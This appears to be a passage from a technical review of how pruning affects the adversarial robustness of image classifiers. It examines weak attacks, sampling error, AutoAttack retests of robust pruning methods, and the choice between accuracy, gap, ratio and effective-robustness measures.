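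This argument assumes that both budgets use pixel values between 0 and 1, the range Merkle and colleagues use to define a valid image. If they measured the $L_2$ budgets on a scale of 0 to 255, there is no contradiction. They don't state the image size, but the contradiction holds for any image smaller than about 1,470 by 1,470 pixels.

The same limit applies to the pruned networks. Their true accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 10 can't exceed their PGD accuracy at 1/255, which heavy pruning lowered. Filter pruning may still give some protection against $L_2$ attacks, but an attack this far from optimal can't show it. This experiment therefore gives no sound support for the advice to prune filters when expecting $L_2$ attacks.

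### Gradient masking

Merkle and colleagues used only attacks that follow gradients because they considered gradient masking not to be an issue for pruning. Gradient masking means that a network's gradients no longer lead attackers to adversarial examples, even though those examples still exist. The assumption is reasonable, since pruning adds no randomness and no step that lacks a gradient. *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models* (2020) reports masking after quantization, a form of compression that rounds a network's numbers to fewer digits. PGD also succeeded on the unpruned ResNet18 where the Carlini-Wagner attack failed, so that network's gradients were usable, and the attack's settings are a likelier cause of the failure than masking.

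But Merkle and colleagues didn't test the assumption on the pruned networks, although the guidelines they partly followed describe how to do so. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends adding an attack that uses no gradients. If it often succeeds on images where the gradient attack fails, the network is probably masking its gradients. The paper also recommends running an attack with no limit on how much it can change an image. If that attack doesn't fool the network on every image, it isn't working properly.

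PGD also had weaknesses in this study. Merkle and colleagues gave it 40 steps of one thirtieth of the budget each, so a pixel can move by at most 1.33 budgets, while crossing the whole allowed range takes 2. With a random start, about a third of the pixels begin too far from the edge they would need to reach. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) also found that PGD in Foolbox and three other libraries returned the last image of its search, even when an earlier one had fooled the network. The $L_\infty$ accuracies are therefore upper limits on the networks' true accuracy under attack. At rate 16, though, the pruned network trails its parent by 19 points, and a better attack would have to lower the parent's accuracy much more than the pruned network's to close that gap. The $L_0$ attack, which works differently, shows the same decline.

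### What 256 images can show

Merkle and colleagues tested ResNet18 on 256 images and the other networks on 1,000. An accuracy measured on $n$ images is an estimate of the accuracy on all images of that kind, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $p$ is the true accuracy. Near 50%, this comes to 3.1 points for 256 images, 1.6 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000, which is the size of the full CIFAR-10 test set.

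The gain of 2.96 points at rate 2 is between seven and eight images out of 256, or about one standard error of a single accuracy. If the errors of the two accuracies being compared were independent, the standard error of their difference would be about 4.2 points. The largest gain in the ResNet18 results for this pruning method is 3.36 points, under $L_0$ at rate 2, so none of the gains is clearly distinguishable from chance.

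At rate 2, accuracy rises for nine of the twelve combinations of attack and budget, but these results aren't independent, because they come from the same trained networks and, apparently, the same images. At rate 4, accuracy rises for six combinations and falls for the other six. Merkle and colleagues suggest that mild pruning mostly removes "blind spots", parts of the network that respond to inputs unlike its training data. They don't test this explanation, and the gain itself may not exist. A small gain is plausible, though, because they report the same pattern for their other networks and Guo and colleagues found a similar rise.

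Chance is a less likely explanation for the losses from heavy pruning. At 1/255, the 19-point drop at rate 16 is about five standard errors even if the two errors were independent, and the 9-point drop at rate 8 is a little over two. The results also support the claim that removing half the weights did no large harm, since the biggest loss at rate 2 was 1.33 points.

Merkle and colleagues trained each network five times from different random starting weights and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it. They trained a new unpruned ResNet18 for each of the nine pruning methods, and these nine baselines should differ only by chance. Their average clean accuracies range from 84.43% to 86.31%, a spread of 1.88 points. The gains in clean accuracy from pruning in the table above are smaller, at 0.44 to 1.25 points.

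Averaging does much less to reduce error from the choice of images. If all five runs used the same 256 images and those images happened to favor the pruned network, every run would share the bias. Five separate sets of images would reduce the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.4. With one set, it is between those values, depending on how often the runs disagree about an image. Averaging also can't correct a poorly tuned attack, since every run uses the same settings.

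### Comparing the networks image by image

The control for sampling error is to attack both networks on the same large set of images and count the images on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number of images that only the pruned network classifies correctly under attack, and $d$ the number that only its parent does. The change in robust accuracy is $(b - d)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + d - \frac{(b-d)^2}{n}}.$$

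Images on which the networks agree affect the formula only through $n$, so the standard error is usually smaller than for two separate samples. If $b = 20$ and $d = 12$ on 256 images, the gain is 3.1 points with a standard error of 2.2, which is weak evidence. With the same proportions on 10,000 images, the standard error would be 0.35 points and the gain would be beyond reasonable doubt. Cinà and colleagues ran their attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so tests of this size are practical.

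Researchers should tune the attack separately for each network and compression rate, and count an image as robust only if every attack within the budget fails on it. For $L_2$, that includes any PGD image whose perturbation fits the budget. In the ResNet18 experiment, this rule alone would have cut the unpruned network's accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 10 from 61.88% to 34.77% or less, and it would have put the filter-pruned networks under the same limit.

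## Robust pruning methods retested with a stronger attack

The networks compared so far were trained in the ordinary way on clean images. Since about 2019, other researchers have combined pruning with adversarial training to try to make networks both small and robust. Their papers often reported that a pruned network kept most of the dense network's robustness with only one weight in ten remaining. Most of these papers measured robustness with PGD. When a group at the University of Cagliari repeated the tests with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was almost always lower than reported.

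### Pruning after, during or before adversarial training

Most methods prune after training. Researchers adversarially train a dense network, remove weights, and adversarially train what is left. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, objected to the usual rule of removing the smallest weights, since a small weight may still matter under attack. They gave each weight a score, froze the weights $w$, and looked for the scores $s$ that solve

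$$\min_{s}\; \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s,k)\big).$$

Here $M(s,k)$ is a mask with a one for each of the $k$ highest scores and a zero everywhere else, $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask, and $\hat{L}$ is the loss on attacked images. The scores start proportional to the weights, so the search begins close to pruning by size. After the search, the surviving weights go through another round of adversarial training.

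HYDRA removes the same share of weights from every layer. HARP, introduced in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), also optimizes the share for each layer, with a penalty while the whole network is larger than its target. On a ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, optimizing only the scores gave 43.69% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD, optimizing only the shares gave 46.64%, and optimizing both gave 50.36%.

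*Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) introduced FlyingBird, which prunes during a single run of adversarial training. It repeatedly deletes small weights and restores an equal number of deleted ones where the gradient is largest, so the sparsity stays constant. Li, Qiu and colleagues introduced TwinRep in *Learning Adversarially Robust Sparse Networks via Weight Reparameterization*. It also prunes during training, but writes each weight as the product of two trainable numbers. Both numbers are usually small, so most products are very close to zero and deleting those weights does little damage.

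The remaining methods prune before the main training. RobustBird, from the same paper as FlyingBird, uses a short adversarial training run to find a sparse subnetwork, then trains that subnetwork from its original starting weights.

### The audit of 26 methods

In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness, 26 of which proposed a robust pruning method. By their count, nine methods were originally tested with AutoAttack and the other 17 mainly with PGD. (Their table marks ten as tested with AutoAttack, perhaps because FlyingBird and RobustBird share a paper.) A few of the methods are older than AutoAttack.

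Even the nine often used AutoAttack on only a few chosen networks and PGD on the rest. Three of the 26 methods were tested using PGD with fewer than ten steps. Only the HYDRA paper reported results at several perturbation budgets. Piras and colleagues also found that researchers who proposed complicated pruning rules rarely compared them with simply removing the smallest weights.

### A first retest in 2023

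Before the benchmark, the same group had retested HYDRA, ADMM (named after its optimization algorithm) and ATMC, which combines pruning with quantization, in *Samples on Thin Ice* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2023). They pruned two networks with each method to 90% and 95% sparsity, then ran AutoAttack on the twelve resulting networks using 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Under the stronger attack, robust accuracy was lower than reported for eleven of the twelve pruned networks. The largest drop was 7.05 points, for an ATMC ResNet-18 at 95% sparsity (42.75% reported, 35.70% measured). The drop was larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% for all six pairs of method and network. If this pattern were general, testing with PGD would understate the harm that heavy pruning does to robustness.

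The exception was an ADMM ResNet-18, which scored 0.70 points higher under AutoAttack than in the original report. This is unlikely to be a real advantage, because AutoAttack includes improved versions of PGD. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, which is enough to explain the difference.

The choice of images probably also made HYDRA look better. Its four networks' clean accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on this sample than in the original paper. Li and colleagues ran AutoAttack on what appear to be two of the same networks, since the clean accuracies match. They measured robust accuracy of 45.5% for the VGG-16 at 90% sparsity and 51.7% for a WideResNet, compared with 46.7% and 52.8% in the 2023 retest.

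The VGG-16 results also show how much of a drop comes from the attack and how much from other changes. Sehwag and colleagues reported 49.5% under PGD, and Li and colleagues' AutoAttack figure is 4.0 points lower. In the later benchmark, Piras and colleagues retrained HYDRA without Sehwag and colleagues' extra training images and got 43.81% under AutoAttack, another 1.7 points lower. Comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly attribute the whole 5.7-point drop to the attack.

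### Which images change after pruning

In the 2023 study, Piras and colleagues also examined which images a network classifies differently after pruning. They estimated how far each test image lies from the dense network's decision boundary, the border between one answer and another, using an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. They then sorted all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by whether the dense and the pruned network each classified the unaltered image correctly.

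Images that only the dense network got right were usually close to its decision boundary. When one such image was paired at random with an image that both networks got right, the first was closer to the boundary 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the network. Images that only the pruned network got right also tended to be close, but less consistently (64% to 80%).

Clean accuracy can therefore change little even when many answers change. When ResNet-18 was pruned to 90% sparsity with ADMM, it got 3.71% of the images newly wrong and 5.04% newly right. Its accuracy rose by 1.33 points, although almost 9% of its answers had switched between right and wrong. Piras and colleagues suggested giving images near the decision boundary more weight in training.

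The effect may not be specific to pruning. Any small shift in a boundary will first affect the images nearest to it, and two dense networks trained from different random starting weights would probably disagree about similar images. The study did not compare dense networks with each other. It also sorted unattacked images, so it doesn't directly show which images lose their robustness.

### The benchmark and its overestimates

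For the larger benchmark, Piras and colleagues found working code for 11 methods. Some of these methods can remove either single weights or filters, so there were 14 versions to test, ten for weights and four for filters. They ran each version on two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with two networks, ResNet18 and VGG16, at three sparsities, which makes 168 pruned networks. They attacked these networks with AutoAttack on the full test sets, using an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The published SVHN tables leave 14 results blank.

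The benchmark's robust accuracy figures for CIFAR-10 were 1.70 to 6.37 points lower than the PGD figures in the original papers. The largest gap was for a ResNet18 pruned with TwinRep to 90% sparsity, which scored 49.30% in the original paper and 42.93% in the benchmark. FlyingBird at the same sparsity scored 50.97% in the original paper and 46.49% in the benchmark.

Piras and colleagues warned that the benchmark did not always use the same sparsity as the original studies. The 1.70-point gap comes from ADMM, which was originally tested with 93.75% of the weights removed, while the benchmark removed 90%. Heavier pruning should have made the original network less robust, so this gap is probably too small. Where the sparsities matched, the gaps ranged from 2.32 to 6.37 points.

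These gaps also combine the effects of two changes, because the benchmark used new networks as well as a new attack. Retraining could have raised or lowered robust accuracy. It clearly did not reproduce the original results for two methods. MAD, which estimates how much each weight matters under attack, scored about 5 points below the result in its paper, and RST, which looks for a robust subnetwork inside an untrained network, scored about 15 points below.

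Li and colleagues ran both attacks on the same networks, which separates the effects of the two changes. They tested TwinRep, HYDRA and BCS (which resamples the network's connections during training) on two architectures at 90% and 99% sparsity. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 3.9 to 4.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD for all twelve networks. The change of attack alone can therefore explain a typical gap in the benchmark. The drop was nearly the same for every method, so switching attacks hardly affected how the methods compared.

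On SVHN it changed the order completely. The table gives Li and colleagues' accuracy in percent for a WideResNet at 90% sparsity.

| Attack | HYDRA | BCS | TwinRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 94.4 | 92.8 | 90.9 |
| FGSM | 88.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| PGD, 50 steps | 43.9 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 38.3 | 55.1 | 56.0 |
| AutoAttack | 30.6 | 47.0 | 53.9 |

HYDRA is the most robust of the three methods by 16 points under FGSM but the least robust by 16 points under AutoAttack. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 points when PGD went from 50 steps to 100, while the other two lost half a point or less. Increasing the number of steps is the usual convergence check, so that check would have shown the problem without AutoAttack.

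### Different dense parents

Pruning after training starts from a dense parent network, and the methods in the benchmark did not all use the same one. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under AutoAttack for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. PwoA trains the pruned network to copy its robust parent's outputs.

| Method | Dense parent | Pruned to 90% sparsity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 44.42 | 43.68 | −0.74 |
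| MAD | 43.50 | 41.10 | −2.40 |
| HYDRA | 46.92 | 43.34 | −3.58 |
| HARP | 49.48 | 45.40 | −4.08 |
| PwoA | 49.48 | 45.35 | −4.13 |

The parent networks' robustness ranges from 43.50% to 49.48%, a spread of 5.98 points, which is more than any of the five methods lost. HARP and PwoA have the most robust pruned networks but lost the most robustness, while ADMM lost the least. HARP's pruned network is 1.72 points more robust than ADMM's, but its parent was 5.06 points more robust than ADMM's parent.

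This doesn't show that ADMM is the better pruning method. A less robust parent network may have less robustness to lose, and retraining could improve networks pruned from a poorly trained parent more than those pruned from a well-trained one. But the ranking of the pruned networks partly reflects how well the dense networks were trained before pruning.

FlyingBird and TwinRep have no parent in this sense, because they prune a network during training. The natural comparison is a dense network trained by the same recipe, but the result depends on which epoch is compared. During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines as the network overfits the training images. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, a dense WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 reached 54.73% robust accuracy at its best epoch and ended at 46.83%. FlyingBird at 80% sparsity reached 55.34% and ended at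 46.79%.

Sparsity therefore gained 0.61 points at the best epoch and nothing at the last one. Comparing one network's best epoch with the other's last would have produced a false difference of about 8 points. At the last epoch, FlyingBird shrank the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 52.60 to 49.41 points. Robust accuracy on test images hardly changed, so the gap shrank because the sparse network fit its attacked training images less well.

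### Filters and single weights at the same sparsity

The benchmark removed single weights at sparsities of 90%, 95% and 99%, and filters at 50%, 75% and 90%. The filter sparsities are lower because networks tolerate losing filters less well. Four methods have both versions at 90%, so the two kinds of pruning can be compared there. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

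| Method | ResNet18, weights | ResNet18, filters | VGG16, weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM | 43.68 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 42.14 |

With the same share of parameters removed, the first three methods scored 4 to 17 points lower when they removed filters than when they removed single weights.

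TwinRep is the exception, with slightly higher robust accuracy on both networks when it prunes filters than when it prunes single weights. Li and colleagues designed a separate version for filter pruning, which mixes the outputs of all the channels during training so that the remaining channels carry information from the deleted ones. That could explain why filter pruning does well, but probably not why it does better than pruning single weights. In their own tests on a ResNet-18 at 70% sparsity, the best result was 49.6% for single weights and 47.7% for channels. In the benchmark, filters lead by 1.37 points on ResNet18 and 0.30 on VGG16, but on SVHN single weights did better again. Each entry comes from one trained network, so the reversal may be due to chance.

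### A simple baseline

To find out how much the complicated pruning rules add, Piras and colleagues also tested the oldest rule, which removes the smallest weights. They ran it once with the same sparsity in every layer and once with LAMP, a formula that sets a different sparsity for each layer without extra training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Sparsity | Same in every layer | LAMP | Gain in points |
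|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 2.50 |
| ResNet18 | 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 2.37 |
| ResNet18 | 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 6.94 |
| VGG16 | 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.58 |
| VGG16 | 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.34 |
| VGG16 | 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 5.55 |

Setting the sparsity by layer improved results by 2.4 to 6.9 points. On ResNet18, the LAMP baseline beat three of the ten specialized methods at 90% sparsity and five at 99%. On VGG16 at 99% sparsity, HYDRA (35.56%) led the uniform baseline by 8.0 points but the LAMP baseline by only 2.5. Most of HYDRA's lead over the uniform baseline could come from how poorly that baseline distributed its pruning across layers.

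HARP and FlyingBird, the two methods that optimize each layer's sparsity, were the only ones with robust accuracy above 40% at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. Piras and colleagues suspected that the two methods led because of this optimization. Zhao and Wressnegger's separate test of HARP's two parts supports that explanation, but the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect because the methods differ in many other ways.

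### The ranking at other budgets

AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. To cover a whole range, Piras and colleagues used FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest change $d_i$ that fools the network on image $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the network is already wrong. They tuned it separately for each pruned network on 2,048 images and ran it on the rest. For $N$ images, robust accuracy at any budget $\epsilon$ is then

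$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } d_i > \epsilon}{N},$$

so a single run gives the whole robustness curve. For example, if the smallest changes for five images are 0, 2/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 12/255, robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

On CIFAR-10, the ranking of the three best methods for removing single weights depended on the attack budget. HARP was the most robust at small budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that nearly every study uses.

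HARP's lead at small budgets comes partly from its higher clean accuracy, since each method's curve starts at its clean accuracy. On ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.38% for HARP, 80.69% for FlyingBird and 76.74% for HYDRA. The gap and the ratio also treat these differences differently. Which method is most robust therefore depends on the attacker's assumed budget, even when the attack is strong.

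### S2AP and a second set of results

In October 2025, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, proposed an addition to methods that choose weights by score. A tiny change in the scores can alter which weights make the cut, so they trained the scores to work well even after a small harmful shift $z$:

$$\min_{s}\; \max_{z}\; \hat{L}\big(w \odot M(s+z,k)\big), \qquad \|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\| \text{ in each layer } l.$$

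At each step, the method shifts the scores in the direction that raises the loss, computes the update from the shifted scores, and then removes the shift. The constant $\gamma$ limits the size of the shift.

The tests also provide a second measurement of HARP and HYDRA, this time with both pruned from the same parent network. HARP's inventors were among the study's coauthors. The table compares the results without S2AP to those from the earlier benchmark. All figures are robust accuracy in percent under AutoAttack at 8/255, for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

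| Sparsity | HARP, benchmark | HARP, S2AP paper | HYDRA, benchmark | HYDRA, S2AP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (parent) | 49.48 | 49.36 | 46.92 | 49.36 |
| 90% | 45.40 | 49.47 | 43.34 | 46.76 |
| 95% | 45.69 | 48.29 | 42.45 | 42.95 |
| 99% | 45.50 | 42.24 | 38.80 | 36.10 |

With a shared parent, HARP beats HYDRA at every sparsity, so its lead in the benchmark was not only due to a better parent. But the two sets of results differ on how much robustness HARP loses as sparsity increases. In the benchmark, it loses 4 points at 90% sparsity and nothing more up to 99%. In the S2AP paper, it loses nothing at 90% and 7 points at 99%. The parents are almost equally robust and the attack is the same, so the difference must come from the pruning and retraining runs. This difference is about as large as the overestimates that the benchmark attributed to weak attacks.

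For HYDRA on VGG16 at 90% sparsity, the two papers' results even suggest opposite effects of pruning on robustness. In the benchmark, robust accuracy rose by about one point, from 42.78% in the parent to 43.81% after pruning. The S2AP paper started from a better parent, and robust accuracy fell by two points, from 45.09% to 43.07%. The pruned networks are less than a point apart.

Adding S2AP raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 23 of 24 comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.3 points, but the size of this gain is uncertain for three reasons. First, S2AP also changes the fine-tuning stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better weights. However, when Piras and colleagues tested the masks before fine-tuning, S2AP still gave higher robust accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons, which supports their explanation that it chooses better weights. Second, they picked $\gamma$ from six values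 by robust accuracy. If they measured it on the test images, some of the gain comes from choosing the best of six values. Third, the standard deviations across runs, up to 1.4 points, are often as large as the gains.

Before fine-tuning, with the parent's weights unchanged, HARP's ResNet18 mask had 49.42% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, against 49.36% for the parent. This is good evidence that 90% of a network's weights can be removed without reducing its robustness on CIFAR-10, at least if adversarial training guides the choice of weights. The result doesn't extend to harder data such as ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. There, a ResNet50's robust accuracy fell from 36.82% to 24.05% with HARP at 90% sparsity, after a shorter round of fine-tuning.

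### One parent, one recipe, both networks under AutoAttack

Researchers comparing robust pruning methods should give every method the same adversarially trained parent and the same retraining recipe. They should run AutoAttack on the parent and on each pruned network, using the full test set, and report both scores and the change between them. They should also test a second parent, since HYDRA's result on VGG16 changed sign with a different parent and a new training run. Repeated runs would show how much of such a reversal is due to chance. For methods that prune during training, researchers should compare against a dense network trained with the same recipe instead of a parent, and use the same rule to choose the epoch for both networks. They also need to decide whether that dense network should be the same size as the pruned one.

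Anyone checking a published result should first test the original weights with a stronger attack, then retrain. The first test shows how much a weak attack inflated the reported robustness, and retraining shows how much the result depends on the training run. The check should also include a network pruned by weight size from the same parent, with sparsity set layer by layer, and a robustness curve for each network.

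## The same results scored as absolute accuracy, gap and ratio

Researchers who run the same strong attack on two networks can still disagree about which is more robust, because they can score the results in several ways. The benchmark of robust pruning methods by Piras and colleagues lists clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy for every network, so readers can also calculate the gap between the two and their ratio. In some cases, which network counts as more robust depends on whether the comparison uses AutoAttack accuracy, the gap or the ratio.

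### A network that loses 14 points and halves its gap

The benchmark's VGG16 pruned with MAD is the clearest case. The table gives its results on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, with accuracies in percent and the gap in percentage points.

| Sparsity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (parent) | 76.06 | 40.30 | 35.76 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 72.09 | 39.80 | 32.29 | 0.55 |
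| 95% | 70.45 | 38.10 | 32.35 | 0.54 |
| 99% | 43.35 | 25.90 | 17.45 | 0.60 |

At 99% sparsity, the pruned network's robust accuracy is 14.4 points lower than its parent's, but its gap is half as large and its ratio is higher. Researchers could conclude that pruning did serious harm if they reported only robust accuracy, or that it halved the damage an attacker can do if they reported only the gap.

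Of 100 typical test images, the parent network classifies 40 correctly even under attack, 36 correctly only without an attack, and 24 incorrectly even without one. For the pruned network, the numbers are 26, 17 and 57. The attack causes fewer new errors in the pruned network because it has fewer correct answers to begin with.

The gap shrinks whenever clean accuracy falls by more points than robust accuracy, and the ratio rises whenever clean accuracy falls by a larger proportion. Here clean accuracy fell by 32.7 points (43% of its starting value) and robust accuracy fell by 14.4 points (36%).

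Scoring by the gap instead of absolute robust accuracy often reverses the verdict on a pruned network, but scoring by the ratio rarely does. The benchmark includes five methods that prune after training, each tested on two networks. In all ten cases, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower at 99% sparsity than in the parent network, yet the gap shrank in five of them. The ratio rose only for MAD on VGG16. That pruned network may also perform worse than it should, since Piras and colleagues could not fully reproduce MAD's published results.

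### What each measure tells a reader

The gap is the share of all images whose classification the attacker can change from right to wrong. The ratio is the share of the network's correct answers that stay correct under attack, so one minus the ratio is the attacker's success rate.

For choosing a network to use, robust accuracy and clean accuracy matter most. If an attacker alters a share $q$ of the images, the expected accuracy is

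$$\text{clean accuracy} - q \times \text{gap}.$$

A small gap is useful only if clean accuracy is high enough. The parent VGG16 scores higher than its 99% sparse version on both accuracies, so it gives more correct answers for every value of $q$.

The gap suits research on how strongly a network reacts to small changes in its input. Barsbey and colleagues use the gap in loss as their main measure because their theory concerns how much a network's layers can amplify an attack. For that purpose, it is reasonable to subtract the errors the network makes even without an attack.

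A network near chance accuracy has almost no gap. A CIFAR-10 network that gives the same answer for every image is right 10% of the time with or without an attack, so its gap is 0 and its ratio is 1, the best possible scores. Some of the small networks that Mądry and colleagues tried to train against PGD behaved this way. The gap in loss can also be 0, because a network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ on every image, attacked or not.

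The ratio can also rise without any image becoming harder to attack. If the parent VGG16 started misclassifying exactly those images that the attacker could already flip, its robust accuracy would stay at 40.30%, but its gap would drop to 0 and its ratio would rise to 1. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) studies the paths that PGD takes through the space of images. It similarly warns that measurements of those paths can look stable when clean accuracy is very low, even though the network is failing. The study therefore uses only images that the network classifies correctly before the attack, and only networks with clean accuracy between 84% and 92%.

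### Two pruned networks, each ahead on something

The choice of measure can also change which pruning method ranks higher. At 99% sparsity on ResNet18, HARP has 83.11% clean and 45.50% robust accuracy, and FlyingBird has 75.40% and 42.02%. HARP leads by 3.5 points on robust accuracy, but FlyingBird has the smaller gap (33.4 points against 37.6) and the higher ratio (0.557 against 0.547).

HARP has the better claim because it would classify more images correctly whatever share of them were attacked. Its lead shrinks from 7.7 points with no attacks to 3.5 when every image is attacked. FlyingBird's gap is smaller because its clean accuracy is lower. FlyingBird leads on the ratio by only one percentage point, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points because each ratio is based on about 8,000 correctly classified images. However, HARP's lead is less secure than it looks, because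 HARP scored about 3 points lower at this sparsity in the S2AP paper.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

Researchers who test networks on noisy or blurred images face the same choice. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich defined one measure that resembles robust accuracy and another that resembles the gap. Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $E_{\text{clean}}$ its error rate on unaltered images. The corruption error is

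$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

and the relative corruption error is

$$\text{relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}.$$

Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% on both measures by definition, and lower scores are better.

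Clean error on ImageNet is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50. Suppose some corruption raises these to 80% and 62%. ResNet-50's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, which is better than AlexNet's. Its relative corruption error, the ratio of the increases in error, is 38.1/36.5, or 104%, which is worse. ResNet-50's published averages over all the corruptions are similar, at 76.7% and 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself" had barely changed between the two networks, and that most of the improvement came from better accuracy.

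The two measures sometimes agree. DenseNet-121 makes more errors on clean images (25.6%) than ResNet-50 but scores better on both corruption measures, at 73.4% and 92.8%.

In *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) write both formulas for any baseline network, so a study of pruning could use the dense parent instead of AlexNet. The formulas also work for attacks. With its parent as the baseline, the 99% sparse VGG16 would have an error of 124% and a relative error of 49%. The relative measure has the same weakness as the gap, because a network that gave the same answer for every image would score a perfect 0%.

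Papers also use the name "relative corruption error" for different measures. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) uses "relative mCE" for the difference between corrupted and clean error, with no baseline network. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), on tissue images, defines relative corruption error as corrupted error divided by clean error. Under this definition, a network whose error rises from 1% to 5% scores 5, and one whose error rises from 40% to 60% scores 1.5, so the far more accurate network looks worse. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) lists another version, corrupted accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the robustness ratio.

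### Accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Effective robustness is an attempt to separate robustness from accuracy without simply subtracting one from the other. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet networks on new kinds of images, such as photographs that other researchers had collected later. Networks with higher clean accuracy nearly always did better on the new images too. Taori and colleagues therefore treated clean accuracy as a confounder. They fitted a trend line $\beta$ to ordinary networks and defined

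$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{accuracy on new images} - \beta(\text{clean accuracy}).$$

They fitted the line on a scale based on the odds of a right answer, $a/(1-a)$ for accuracy $a$. Suppose the line shows that these odds usually halve on the new images. A network with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4, which fall to 2, so its expected accuracy is 66.7%. One with 90% has odds of 9, which fall to 4.5, so its expected accuracy is 81.8%. If the two networks actually score 75% and 76%, as in an example from the paper, their effective robustness is +8.3 and −5.8 points, so the first network is more robust by this measure despite scoring slightly lower on the new images.

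Taori and colleagues pointed out that a network can have high effective robustness and still be a poor choice, so they added a second measure, relative robustness. This is the change in accuracy on the new images when a robustness method is applied. On sets of similar video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points, but the ResNet50 networks among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. They were more accurate on these frames than their low clean accuracy predicted, but less accurate than ordinary networks. The 99% sparse VGG16 has the same problem.

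Later work found that the trend line can mislead. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) confirmed the trend on many datasets but found it weaker for some corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. The line also depends on which clean test set researchers use. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained on ImageNet with networks trained on CIFAR-10, using a newer set of CIFAR-like images. The ImageNet networks looked more robust when the line used clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and less robust when it used clean accuracy on ImageNet. When the line used both, their effective robustness fell from 3.91 points to 0.56. The choice of clean test set therefore matters for pruning studies that retrain on extra images, as HYDRA's inventors did.

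Average accuracy over a whole test set can hide an opposite trend in part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested networks on chest X-rays from a hospital system that was not in their training data. Across networks, accuracy on these X-rays had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on X-rays from hospitals in the training data. On a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays, the correlation was −0.60. They used an algorithm to search for a subset with a negative correlation, but checked the result on networks that were not used in the search. On PACS, another image dataset, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

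A line fitted to natural images is unlikely to hold under attack. Ordinarily trained networks score about zero at 8/255 whatever their clean accuracy, so a line fitted to their robust accuracy would be flat and effective robustness would equal robust accuracy. Fitting a line for adversarially trained networks would require many dense networks with a wide range of clean accuracies. The benchmark's four dense VGG16 networks range only from 74.65% to 80.18% clean accuracy, which is too narrow to predict what a dense network with 43% clean accuracy would score under attack.

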